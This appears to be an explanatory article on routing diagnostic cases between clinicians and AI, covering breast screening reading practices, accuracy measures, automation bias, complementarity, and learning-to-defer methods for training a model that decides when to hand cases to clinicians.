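# Routing diagnostic cases between clinicians and AI

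## How medical images are read and where AI can divide the work

Routing, in diagnostic medicine, means deciding case by case who reads an examination: an AI system alone, one clinician, several clinicians, or a clinician with AI help. Routing could save labour for hospitals and screening programmes, because radiologists are scarce and software can take over part of their reading. It could also improve accuracy. AI advice improves clinicians' decisions on some cases and worsens them on others, so a scheme that showed the advice only where it helps should be more accurate than one that shows it on every case. A scheme can easily save labour without improving accuracy, and much of the difficulty in judging routing is in distinguishing these two benefits.

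Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening programmes, which invite healthy women for a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) every two or three years. Nearly all the images are normal, yet in much of Europe two people read every one, so screening is a natural place to study whether every image needs the same attention.

### One mammogram, two readers

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes how images are read in Norway's breast screening programme. Two breast radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion), an arrangement known as double reading. If both give 1 to both breasts, the woman needs no further screening until her next invitation. If either radiologist gives a score of 2 or more, her images go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall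 her for further tests. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, 3.2% ended in recall and 0.63% in a cancer diagnosis. The median reading time was 25 seconds.

A recalled woman may have more imaging, a biopsy (a tissue sample) or a short-term follow-up. Most recalled women turn out to be healthy. In Norway, about one in five had cancer.

Many other countries use arbitration instead of a meeting, with a third reader settling disagreements. Within the UK, some services arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others arbitrate every proposed recall, and the second reader may or may not see the first reader's decision (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

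In mammography screening, a second reader increases the number of women flagged for recall, and an arbiter then reduces it. In English data from *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026), at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 12.4% of 86,287 women at their first screening, but the programme finally recalled 7.5%. The second reader also finds additional cancers. In Dutch data from *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second radiologist added 612 recalls among 99,013 women, and 82 of the women recalled this way had cancer.

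The benefit of double reading is less certain than its universal use might suggest. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies in which double reading caught 83% of cancers and single reading caught 75%, with wide and overlapping margins of error. All three studies used film, which digital mammography has since replaced. When the guideline panel voted on the size of the benefit, ten members called it small and nine called it moderate.

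In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and decides alone. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2023) reports that radiologists using tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, judged 8.3% of examinations abnormal and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000. Norway, which uses two readers, recalls far fewer women and finds slightly more cancers, but the ages and machines differ too, so the gap does not measure the value of a second reader. Routing a mammogram to a single reader would remove a reading in Norway but would not change usual practice in the United States.

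### Counting right and wrong answers

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose 10,000 women attend screening, and 60 of them have a cancer that is found either at screening or before the next invitation. The readers recall 320 women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 48 | 272 | 320 |
| Not recalled | 12 | 9,668 | 9,680 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reading flags: 48 of 60, or 80%.
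- Specificity is the share of healthy women whom it clears: 9,668 of 9,940, or 97.3%.
- The recall rate is 320 of 10,000, or 3.2%.
- The cancer detection rate is 48 in 10,000, usually written as 4.8 per 1,000.
- The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer: 48 of 320, or 15%.
- Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Here there are 12.

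Because cancer is rare, percentages mislead about numbers of people. One point of specificity is 99 women in this cohort; ten points of sensitivity is 6 women. (Whether 99 needless recalls are worse than 6 delayed diagnoses is a value judgement, and every scheme makes it somewhere.)

Sensitivity also depends heavily on which cancers are counted, so two sensitivities are comparable only if the studies had comparable follow-up. Kelly and colleagues tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms. Its sensitivity was 91% when they counted only cancers found by the original screen, but 54% when they also included interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. With these later cancers included, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 44%.

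Positive predictive value can mislead in a similar way, because its denominator varies. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, the source of American benchmarks, distinguishes three versions, calculated per abnormal reading, per biopsy recommended and per biopsy performed. In the Dutch study, the first reader's value was 21% per recall and 52% per biopsy.

Interval cancers help show whether a new scheme is missing cancers, but the evidence arrives slowly. If the scheme wrongly clears a woman, the error appears in no statistic until she has symptoms or returns for her next screen, which may be years later. Not all interval cancers are reading errors. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, reviewers who know where to look can see 20–25% of them on the earlier mammogram. That would be perhaps 3 of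 the 12 in the invented cohort.

### Risk scores and cutoffs

AI software for mammography analyzes the images and gives them a risk score, a number for how suspicious they are. Some products also score individual regions, for instance from 1 to 100, and mark the suspicious ones. A score of 60 means more suspicious than a score of 40, but it does not by itself mean a 60% chance of cancer.

Someone has to pick a cutoff before an AI's scores can be used to sort cases. Suppose that in the invented cohort the AI scores 500 women above a high cutoff, and 45 of them have cancer. Lowering the cutoff to include 1,500 women might catch 54 cancers. That would raise sensitivity from 75% to 90% and lower specificity from 95% to 85%, with no change to the software. Vendors call each setting an operating point. About two weeks into a trial run at two London services, Kelly and colleagues changed the operating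 point because the AI was flagging too many women. The share it would have recalled fell from 11.3% to 6.7% at one service and from 12.3% to 10% at the other. Some of the drop came from the changing mix of women, since the human readers' recall rates shifted as well.

Human readers have cutoffs too, though these can't be read directly. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, a Dutch study, estimated that if radiologists there flagged one percentage point fewer women, they would detect 0.65 fewer cancers per 1,000, while flagging one point more would detect only 0.29 more. As the recall rate rises, each further increase finds fewer additional cancers.

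In routing, the cutoff does a different job. It settles who looks at the images, and leaves open whether the woman comes back. A woman just under a recall cutoff goes home. A woman just under a routing cutoff may get one reader where her neighbour gets two. (How programmes pick the number is a problem of its own.)

### Why the same advice helps and harms

Showing radiologists the AI's marks tends to improve their reading slightly on average. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, cite a reader study in which sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. But readers can do worse on a particular group of patients even when the average improves. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a July 2026 experiment in which ten readers went through a test set without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.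 On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Consistent with this, eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the images of these cancers. On healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, possibly because many of the marks came with low scores that reassured readers who were already suspicious.

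This is called automation bias, which means following an automated suggestion when one's own reading would have been better. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes a starker case, in which 27 radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience helped there, but it is a poor basis for deciding who should get AI help. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, neither years of practice nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who did better with AI and who did worse.

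Both mammography experiments included far more AI errors than a clinic would see (28 of 60 cases in the eye-tracking study and 12 of the last 40 in the other), so they are good evidence that AI errors cause harm but not of how often those errors occur. A rough calculation shows how the harm can matter even when errors are less common. Suppose the AI marks 54 of the 60 cancers in the invented cohort and misses 6. If the marks raise readers' sensitivity by 5 points on the 54, nearly 3 more women are diagnosed. If the lack of marks lowers sensitivity by 32 points on the 6, as in the experiment, about 2 fewer are. The programme's reported net gain of about one diagnosis would be accurate but would not show these losses.

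An ideal routing scheme would keep the 3 and avoid losing the 2, but nobody knows in advance which 6 cancers the AI has missed. Hiding the AI's marks doesn't obviously help, because in these images there are no marks on the cancer. The scheme would have to keep the reader from knowing that the AI found nothing.

### The available routes

| Route | What happens | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
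| AI alone | The score clears the examination, or triggers recall, and no person looks | The software, at a cutoff that people set beforehand |
| One reader | One clinician reads the images | That clinician |
| Two readers | Two clinicians read; a meeting or third reader settles disagreements | The two readers if they agree, otherwise the meeting or third reader |
| Reader with AI marks | The clinician sees the AI's marks or scores while reading | The clinician, who may overrule the AI |
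| Reader without AI marks | The AI may have chosen the route, but the clinician reads unaided | The clinician |

The last two rows describe what a reader sees, so a programme can combine either with one reader or two, or let the AI replace a reader. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) assessed 17 arrangements on 10,889 women in the Aberdeen region, one live and the rest in simulation. In the live arrangement, two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, her images went to further human review. This happened 1,345 times and led to 55 recalls and 11 detected cancers. In one simulated arrangement, the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that the woman did not need to be recalled. A person still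 makes that decision, but if both the person and the AI miss something, no second reader checks the images.

Official advice on these routes conflicts. The July 2026 printing of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favours double reading with AI support and advises against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader. Both recommendations rest on very low-certainty evidence. Italian medical societies, in guidelines covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*, want to use AI to assign each mammogram to one or two readers.

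The reading time that AI could save is also fairly small. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms in Norway takes 6.5 years of full-time work annually, 9% of the workload of radiologists at the breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free about 3.3 of those years. If recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5% as a result, the extra assessments would take 4.6 years of full-time work.

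### Three things a scheme could sort by

A routing scheme can sort cases by risk, AI uncertainty or human difficulty, which are easily confused. Risk is how likely the woman is to have cancer. AI uncertainty is how little one should trust the software's answer on a given image, perhaps because the image is unlike its training images. Human difficulty is how likely a competent reader is to get the case wrong.

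A case's risk is often a poor guide to how hard it is to read. A large spiky mass is high risk and nearly impossible to miss. A healthy woman's first mammogram may be low risk but hard to read because there are no earlier images to compare it with. Quinn and colleagues found that the two readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones, and such disagreement is a fair but crude measure of how hard images are for people to read. The same images may not be hard for software. On first screens, the AI in Kelly and colleagues' study would have recalled 7.1% of women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, while finding at least as many cancers.

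AI uncertainty is the least developed of the three bases for sorting cases. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented at a radiology conference in late 2026, that gives the reader an estimate of how reliable its interpretation is. It had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value (the share of cleared women who are healthy) of 94.6%. Clearing all 10,000 women in the invented cohort without looking at their images would give a higher negative predictive value, 99.4%, so the test set almost certainly had a much larger share of cancers than a screening population does. A system can also be wrong while reporting low uncertainty, and sorting by uncertainty would not flag those cases.

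Most screening trials sort cases by risk, including the Swedish MASAI trial, which sent low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two. This is understandable because the AI products supply risk scores, and so many mammograms score low that using fewer readers for them saves a lot of work. But some of those mammograms show cancers that the AI scored too low, and the score can't distinguish them from the other low-scoring mammograms.

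## Checking who reads which cases best

However a scheme sorts cases, routing can raise accuracy only if the clinician and the AI make mistakes on different cases. Researchers call this complementarity. If the AI makes all of the clinician's mistakes and some others, no division of the work will be more accurate than the clinician alone, and a hospital can at best save labour without losing much accuracy.

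Average accuracy doesn't show who reads which cases best, because two readers who are each right on 92% of cases may share all of their errors or none of them. To find out, a hospital needs to have the same cases read by clinicians alone, by the AI alone, and by clinicians who can see the AI's output. It then checks each reading against a reference diagnosis and counts the cases that only the clinician got right, those that only the AI got right, and those that both got wrong.

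### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 are easy and 100 are hard. "Hard" must refer to something the hospital can recognise before anyone reads the image, such as a lack of earlier images for comparison.

| Who reads | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 96% | 80% | 944 |
| AI alone | 98% | 70% | 952 |
| Clinician with AI | 97% | 75% | 948 |
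| AI on easy cases, clinician alone on hard ones | 98% | 80% | 962 |

AI assistance gives the clinician 9 more right answers on the easy cases and 5 fewer on the hard ones. The first three totals show only the net gain of 4 over the clinician's 944, so a hospital going by them would conclude that assistance is mildly useful. Perfect routing avoids the loss on the hard cases because the clinician reads them unaided. It sends no cases to the clinician with AI, because that combination is second best in both groups.

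Real routers make mistakes. Suppose this one sends 36% of each group to the wrong reader. The clinician then gets 324 easy cases, which loses about 6.5 right answers, and the AI gets 36 hard ones, which loses 3.6. Together these losses wipe out the lead of 10 over the AI alone. (If the router mis-sends a share *e* of each group, the total is 962 − 28*e*, which falls to 952 when *e* is 10/28.) Each hard case sent to the clinician adds 0.10 right answers and each easy one subtracts 0.02, so at least one in six of the clinician's cases must be hard for routing to match the AI alone. Random routing would give the clinician one hard case in ten, so the router has to be clearly better than chance, though not excellent.

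Whether routing looks useful depends on what it is compared with. At the break-even point, the clinician reads 388 cases instead of 1,000, and accuracy is higher than when the clinician reads them all. A vendor could truthfully report both facts, although the AI alone would have done just as well.

The percentages also leave open how the errors overlap. If they fell independently within each group, the cross-tabulation would look like this:

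| | Both right | Only clinician right | Only AI right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 847 | 17 | 35 | 1 |
| Hard | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| All | 903 | 41 | 49 | 7 |

Someone who always knew whether the clinician or the AI was right would score 993. That overstates what a router can achieve, because much of the disagreement is luck. Two equally skilled clinicians would also disagree on some cases, and picking the right one afterwards would appear to beat both. A router can use only the information available beforehand, which in this example brings it to 962. A rule that uses only the AI's confidence has its own upper limit.

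The hard group also needs to be large. In 100 hard cases, the clinician leads the AI by 24 cases to 14. The margin of error on that difference of 10 is about 12, so 100 cases are too few to rule out that the AI reads hard cases equally well. Two hundred would probably be enough.

Finally, the count should be done separately for people with and without the disease. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) compared three radiologists with an AI on children's abdominal X-rays, looking for a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI's sensitivity was 82%, while the radiologists' was 50% alone and 48% with the AI's help. With that help, however, the radiologists' specificity rose from 77% to 93%, compared with 82% for the AI alone. Whether a hospital would prefer the AI alone or the assisted radiologists therefore depends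 on whether it is more worried about missed cases or false alarms.

### Chest X-rays read with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 X-rays, which gives a probability for each finding on a list. Depending on the experimental condition, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They gave their own probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The reference was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

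When a radiologist reads the same image twice, memory of the first reading may influence the second. The experiment therefore used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 cases each and never saw a case twice. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it, so the AI's effect can't be separated from the effect of a second look.

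The researchers released the readings in 2025 as a public dataset, Collab-CXR. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, counts 314,400 usable probabilities in it, covering 15 findings. Only 68 of the radiologists read the same cases with and without AI, so only their readings can be used to count directly how many wrong answers became right with AI and how many right answers became wrong. The averages are again not very informative. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used the dataset to train a router and reported accuracy of 91.9% for the pooled radiologists, 92.0% for the AI and 92.3% for the radiologists with AI.

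Agarwal and colleagues focused on two broad and fairly common findings, where there is more room for error. The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their assessments and those predictions shrank by 18%, but their agreement with the specialists did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve it, reducing the average error by 4%.

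The AI's and the radiologists' predictions complemented each other, but the radiologists failed to take advantage of this. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the unaided radiologists' predictions scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The flat average also hid opposite effects. Assistance helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when the AI's prediction was uncertain. It helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt those who had confidently (and usually correctly) ruled the finding out.

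### How extra information made readings worse

Someone who combines evidence correctly can't be worse off, on average, for having more of it. The harm must therefore come from how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model of this:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds from own reading)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a finding is present to the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the amount by which its prediction should shift the log-odds. For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the reader counts only the new part of the AI's evidence. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have.

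Underweighting the AI's prediction wouldn't by itself make readers worse, because they would still adjust in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm came from a second error. Readers treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though it was based on the same image they had read.

For example, suppose 20% of patients have a finding, and for one patient a radiologist puts its probability at 60% while the AI gives 40%. The AI's figure is above the base rate, so it seems to support the finding, and a radiologist with the estimated weights would move up to about 65%. But if the AI usually gives 60% or more on images that look this suspicious to a radiologist, 40% is evidence against the finding, and the radiologist should move down. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap moves radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those assessments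 radiologists did perform worse with AI.

The paper calls the underweighting "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias. I don't think this finding has to conflict with the mammography experiments in which wrong AI marks misled readers, because a reader can trust the AI too little overall and still let it change a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Dividing the cases instead of assisting on all of them

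Agarwal and colleagues used the same data to work out the best route for a case at each level of the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They also assumed that a false alarm costs half as much as a missed finding, roughly the ratio implied by the radiologists' own decisions. Then they varied the dollar cost of a missed finding.

For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the AI decides almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists take on more, up to 51% of cases, and they read most of those without AI. Few cases go to radiologists assisted by AI because, as in the worked example, the AI alone did better still where its predictions helped radiologists, and radiologists did better without its predictions where those were uncertain. Compared with having unaided radiologists read everything,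 the most accurate division of cases reduced the cost of errors and saved $4.90 of reading time per patient.

This is a good argument against showing AI output on every case by default, but the gain was calculated without routing any patients this way. The reference standard is expert opinion, which may be wrong. The analysis also considers each finding separately, but a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check one finding will normally report on the others as well, so routing might save less time than calculated.

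Whether the radiologist should see the AI's prediction on uncertain cases may depend on the task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a similar experiment on online fact-checking. People again gave the AI too little weight, and they made less effort when it was confident. In the 2025 version of the paper, the best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident, and gave people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. In both experiments, most of the gain came from choosing whether a person or the AI decides each case.

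Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* that people's answers depend on how a system presents its output, and that many theoretical models of routing leave this out. A hospital that tests its readers with one display and then installs another has not measured how well they read cases with the new one.

### Which radiologists gain from AI

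A hospital might prefer to give AI only to the readers it helps. The 2024 study *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, by Yu and colleagues, examined 140 of the radiologists in the experiment. AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase on a 100-point probability scale, a meaningful spread given that unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Yu and colleagues tested whether a radiologist's experience or skill predicted how much AI helped, and found no reliable pattern.

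Yu and colleagues found a strong correlation between radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI when both were measured on the same readings. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the correlation was no longer significant. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some unaided cases will look weak, and will also seem to gain a lot when reading the same cases with AI. A hospital that uses a single set of readings both to choose its routes and to estimate their benefit will have the same problem.

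Martin reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Accuracy across the 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more than equally calibrated colleagues, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues. These differences are large compared with the average gain of half a point, but tiny compared with the variation between individual radiologist–patient pairs, which had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. In a subset of 140 radiologists, neither association was statistically significant. The two traits therefore seem a weak basis for deciding who should get AI.

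Experience may matter more in other tasks. In a Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), AI raised sensitivity by 4.7 points among junior residents and 8.7 among senior residents, but by only 2 among consultants. But the margin of error for the consultants' gain ran from −1.9 to 6.4 points, so they may have gained as much as the junior residents did.

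The AI's own errors better predicted when assistance would do harm. Yu and colleagues found that assistance reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but increased it by 17 points when the prediction was off by more than 80. Such large AI errors were rare, occurring in 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 where the prediction was within 20 points.

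Sorting cases by the AI's uncertainty would not flag those where its prediction is off by more than 80 points out of 100, because a prediction that far off must be confident. Letting the AI decide whenever it is confident would also remove the radiologist who might have rejected the wrong prediction. This rule can still protect patients from the harm caused by uncertain predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that this harm was common enough to cancel the benefits of AI assistance.

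### Whether training would change the answer

All of this assumes that radiologists keep using AI as they do now, but perhaps they could learn to use it better. That would change the best division of work considerably. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal reader would never do better without the AI's prediction, so there would be no reason to withhold it. Automating some readings would still be worthwhile because it saves time. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, and assisted readers would take the rest.

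The experiment suggests that brief training may not be enough. Before starting, participants received written instructions, a video, information on the AI's accuracy and fifty example cases with its output, and they had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. Some could also earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference, so lack of effort is probably not the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to future research to study longer training and what kind would work.

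Evidence from ordinary practice covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American health system as it introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. The authors say the data fit either explanation, and deciding between them would require knowing which of the rejected findings were real. Radiologists still differed widely after five years of use, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others accepting nearly all.

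It makes sense for a hospital to repeat the three-way comparison after its readers have used the AI for a year or so, since the best route may change. Another approach is to change the AI. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring called training people to combine such information a hard task and suggested building AI that concentrates on what readers are not already looking at. A radiologist would be right to treat that AI's prediction as independent evidence.

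## Training a model to decide when to defer

Agarwal and colleagues divided their cases by a single number, the AI's prediction. In an approach called learning to defer, a trained model could use more than that, including the image itself, to estimate whether the clinician or the AI is more likely to be right about a given case. Researchers call the part that makes the choice a rejector, because the idea grew out of older software that rejected the cases it was unsure of. "Router" describes it better, since it now chooses between the clinician and the AI.

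### Rejecting cases when the AI is unsure

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied when a character-recognition machine should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed *c* for declining. If the machine's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the machine should decline when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.15, it should decline whenever its chance of error is above 15%.

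Chow's rule requires no information about a hospital's clinicians, which makes it convenient but is also its main fault. It uses a fixed cost *c* for everything that happens after the AI declines a case, which is accurate only if the clinician is equally likely to be wrong on every case.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" and showed that Chow's setting is the special case in which the person who receives the deferred cases has a constant error. Its example is an AI that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the AI would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the AI's diagnosis, even though the AI is unsure.

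### The best rule for a clinician who also makes mistakes

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote down what a scheme of this kind should minimise. With a cost of asking the clinician, *c*(*x*), the loss on a case *x* is:

loss = [AI wrong] × [AI decides] + ([clinician wrong] + *c*(*x*)) × [clinician decides]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. Training aims to minimize the average loss over all cases.

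The choice on one case doesn't affect the loss on another, so the best rule can treat each case separately. If the AI decides, the expected loss is the AI's chance of error given *x*. If the clinician decides, it is the clinician's chance of error given *x*, plus the penalty for asking. The router should defer when the expected loss is smaller with the clinician.

In the three invented cases below, this rule and Chow's give different decisions. Chow's rule defers when the model's chance of error is above 15%. Asking a clinician carries a penalty of 0.02, where an error carries a penalty of 1.

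| Case | AI's chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | Chow's rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 30% | 40% | Defer (loss 0.42) | AI decides (loss 0.30) |
| X-ray of a patient whose history the clinician knows | 10% | 2% | AI decides (loss 0.10) | Defer (loss 0.04) |
| Blurred image, hard for both | 20% | 19% | Defer (loss 0.21) | AI decides (loss 0.20) |

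In the first case, deferring adds ten errors per hundred patients. In the third, the clinician is slightly more accurate than the AI, but a hundred readings would prevent one error and cost as much as two errors. The second case is probably the most important for patients, because the AI's confidence would not prompt anyone to check its answer. The clinician does better in that case because of information the AI never receives, and the router has to learn to predict from the image alone when such information tends to help.

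If clinicians have time for only a fixed number of cases, the router should defer the ones where clinicians have the largest advantage over the AI. Raising the penalty for deferring until the number of deferrals falls to that limit has the same effect.

In screening, a loss that counts all errors equally could teach a router never to defer. In the invented cohort of 10,000 women, the readers made 284 errors, of which 12 were missed cancers and 272 were needless recalls. Software that cleared every woman would make only 60 errors, but it would miss every cancer. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows a different weight for each kind of error. With it, the readers do better than this software if a missed cancer counts for more than 5.7 needless recalls. Somebody has to choose the weights before training starts, but most of the experiments below simply count errors equally.

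### Why the loss needs a substitute

Neural networks learn by small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A loss that counts errors gives no such direction, because a small adjustment usually changes no answers and leaves the loss the same. When an answer does flip, the loss jumps.

Training a model to decide when to defer is hard even for methods that don't rely on small adjustments. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied a simple case in which the AI and the router each draw a straight boundary through the data, and some pair of boundaries makes no errors. They proved that no fast algorithm can be relied on to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a large class of problems widely believed to be hard turns out to be easy. Without deferral, finding a perfect straight boundary when one exists is a routine calculation.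 The paper also gives an exact method, but it is only fast enough for moderately sized datasets.

Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss chosen so that minimising it also leads to the best rule.

### Deferral as an extra diagnosis

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more diagnosis. The network produces a score for each possible diagnosis and one for deferral, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. In use, the largest share wins. If it belongs to deferral, the case goes to the clinician. For each training image, the loss is:

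surrogate = −log(share of the true diagnosis) − [clinician right] × log(share of deferral)

The first term is large when the true diagnosis has a small share, so it pushes the network towards the right answer on every image. The second term pushes the network towards deferral, but only on images that the clinician got right. Where the clinician was wrong, the second term is zero, which leaves the usual loss for training a classifier.

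The terms of the surrogate loss can be treated as votes. Suppose 100 training images look alike to the network, 70 show pneumonia, 30 don't, and the clinician was right about 90. The first term gives 70 votes to "pneumonia" and 30 to "no pneumonia", and the second gives 90 to "defer". The loss is lowest when the shares the network assigns to these three options match the votes, at 37%, 16% and 47%. The model then defers, because the clinician was right 90 times and the AI's best answer would have been right 70 times. This rule is the best one when consulting the clinician carries no penalty, and Mozannar and Sontag also give a weighted version for other penalties.

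Mozannar and Sontag proved that the surrogate leads to the best rule in general, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any pattern. Real networks can't be good at everything, which is a reason to train the AI and the router together, so that the AI concentrates on the images that clinicians get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag encourage this by reducing the weight of the first term on images the clinician got right. However, Verma and Nalisnick noted in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) that any change to that weight loses the guarantee of reaching the best rule.

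Mozannar and colleagues point out that an AI trained to complement a clinician may perform poorly on the cases it hands over. A hospital couldn't then use it to advise the clinician on those cases, or to cover for a clinician who is away.

The guarantee also provides little assurance for networks with limited capacity. Mozannar and colleagues tested the 2020 surrogate on artificial data for which some pair of straight boundaries gave perfect accuracy, and it reached 89.1%. Their own surrogate, which adds no penalty when the model misdiagnoses a case that the clinician gets right, reached 97.9%. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), several later losses for choosing among many experts inherited the 2020 surrogate's weakness.

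### Learning where the clinician is unreliable

Madras and colleagues trained a network to give both a diagnosis and a probability of deferring. Its loss averages the AI's loss and the clinician's loss, weighted by that probability, and can add a penalty for each deferral. Mozannar and Sontag later showed that this loss doesn't always lead to the best rule for deferring, and in their experiments it did worse than simple baselines.

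The 2017 experiments show how knowing about the decision-maker can help a model decide when to defer. In one, a model predicted from insurance records whether patients had other serious illnesses. A second program, which had access to each patient's main condition, simulated the doctor. The researchers made this program less reliable for men by flipping 30% of its answers about them. The model that learned to defer sent the simulated doctor more of the women's cases and fewer of the men's, especially compared with a model that considered only its own confidence. In the corresponding experiment on court records, dividing cases between the model and a simulated decision-maker gave the most accurate results, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model.

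Estimates of the clinician's reliability are useful beyond the routing decision. For example, a hospital that wants to change the penalty for deferring needs these estimates, because a ranking of the options isn't enough. Verma and Nalisnick found that the 2020 surrogate can produce impossible estimates. In the voting example, deferral has a share of 90/190, and dividing it by the remaining 100/190 recovers the clinician's 90% accuracy. But training doesn't prevent the share from rising above a half, and a share of 60% would imply an accuracy of 150%. In a test on everyday photographs with a simulated expert, 39.4% of the estimates were above 100%.

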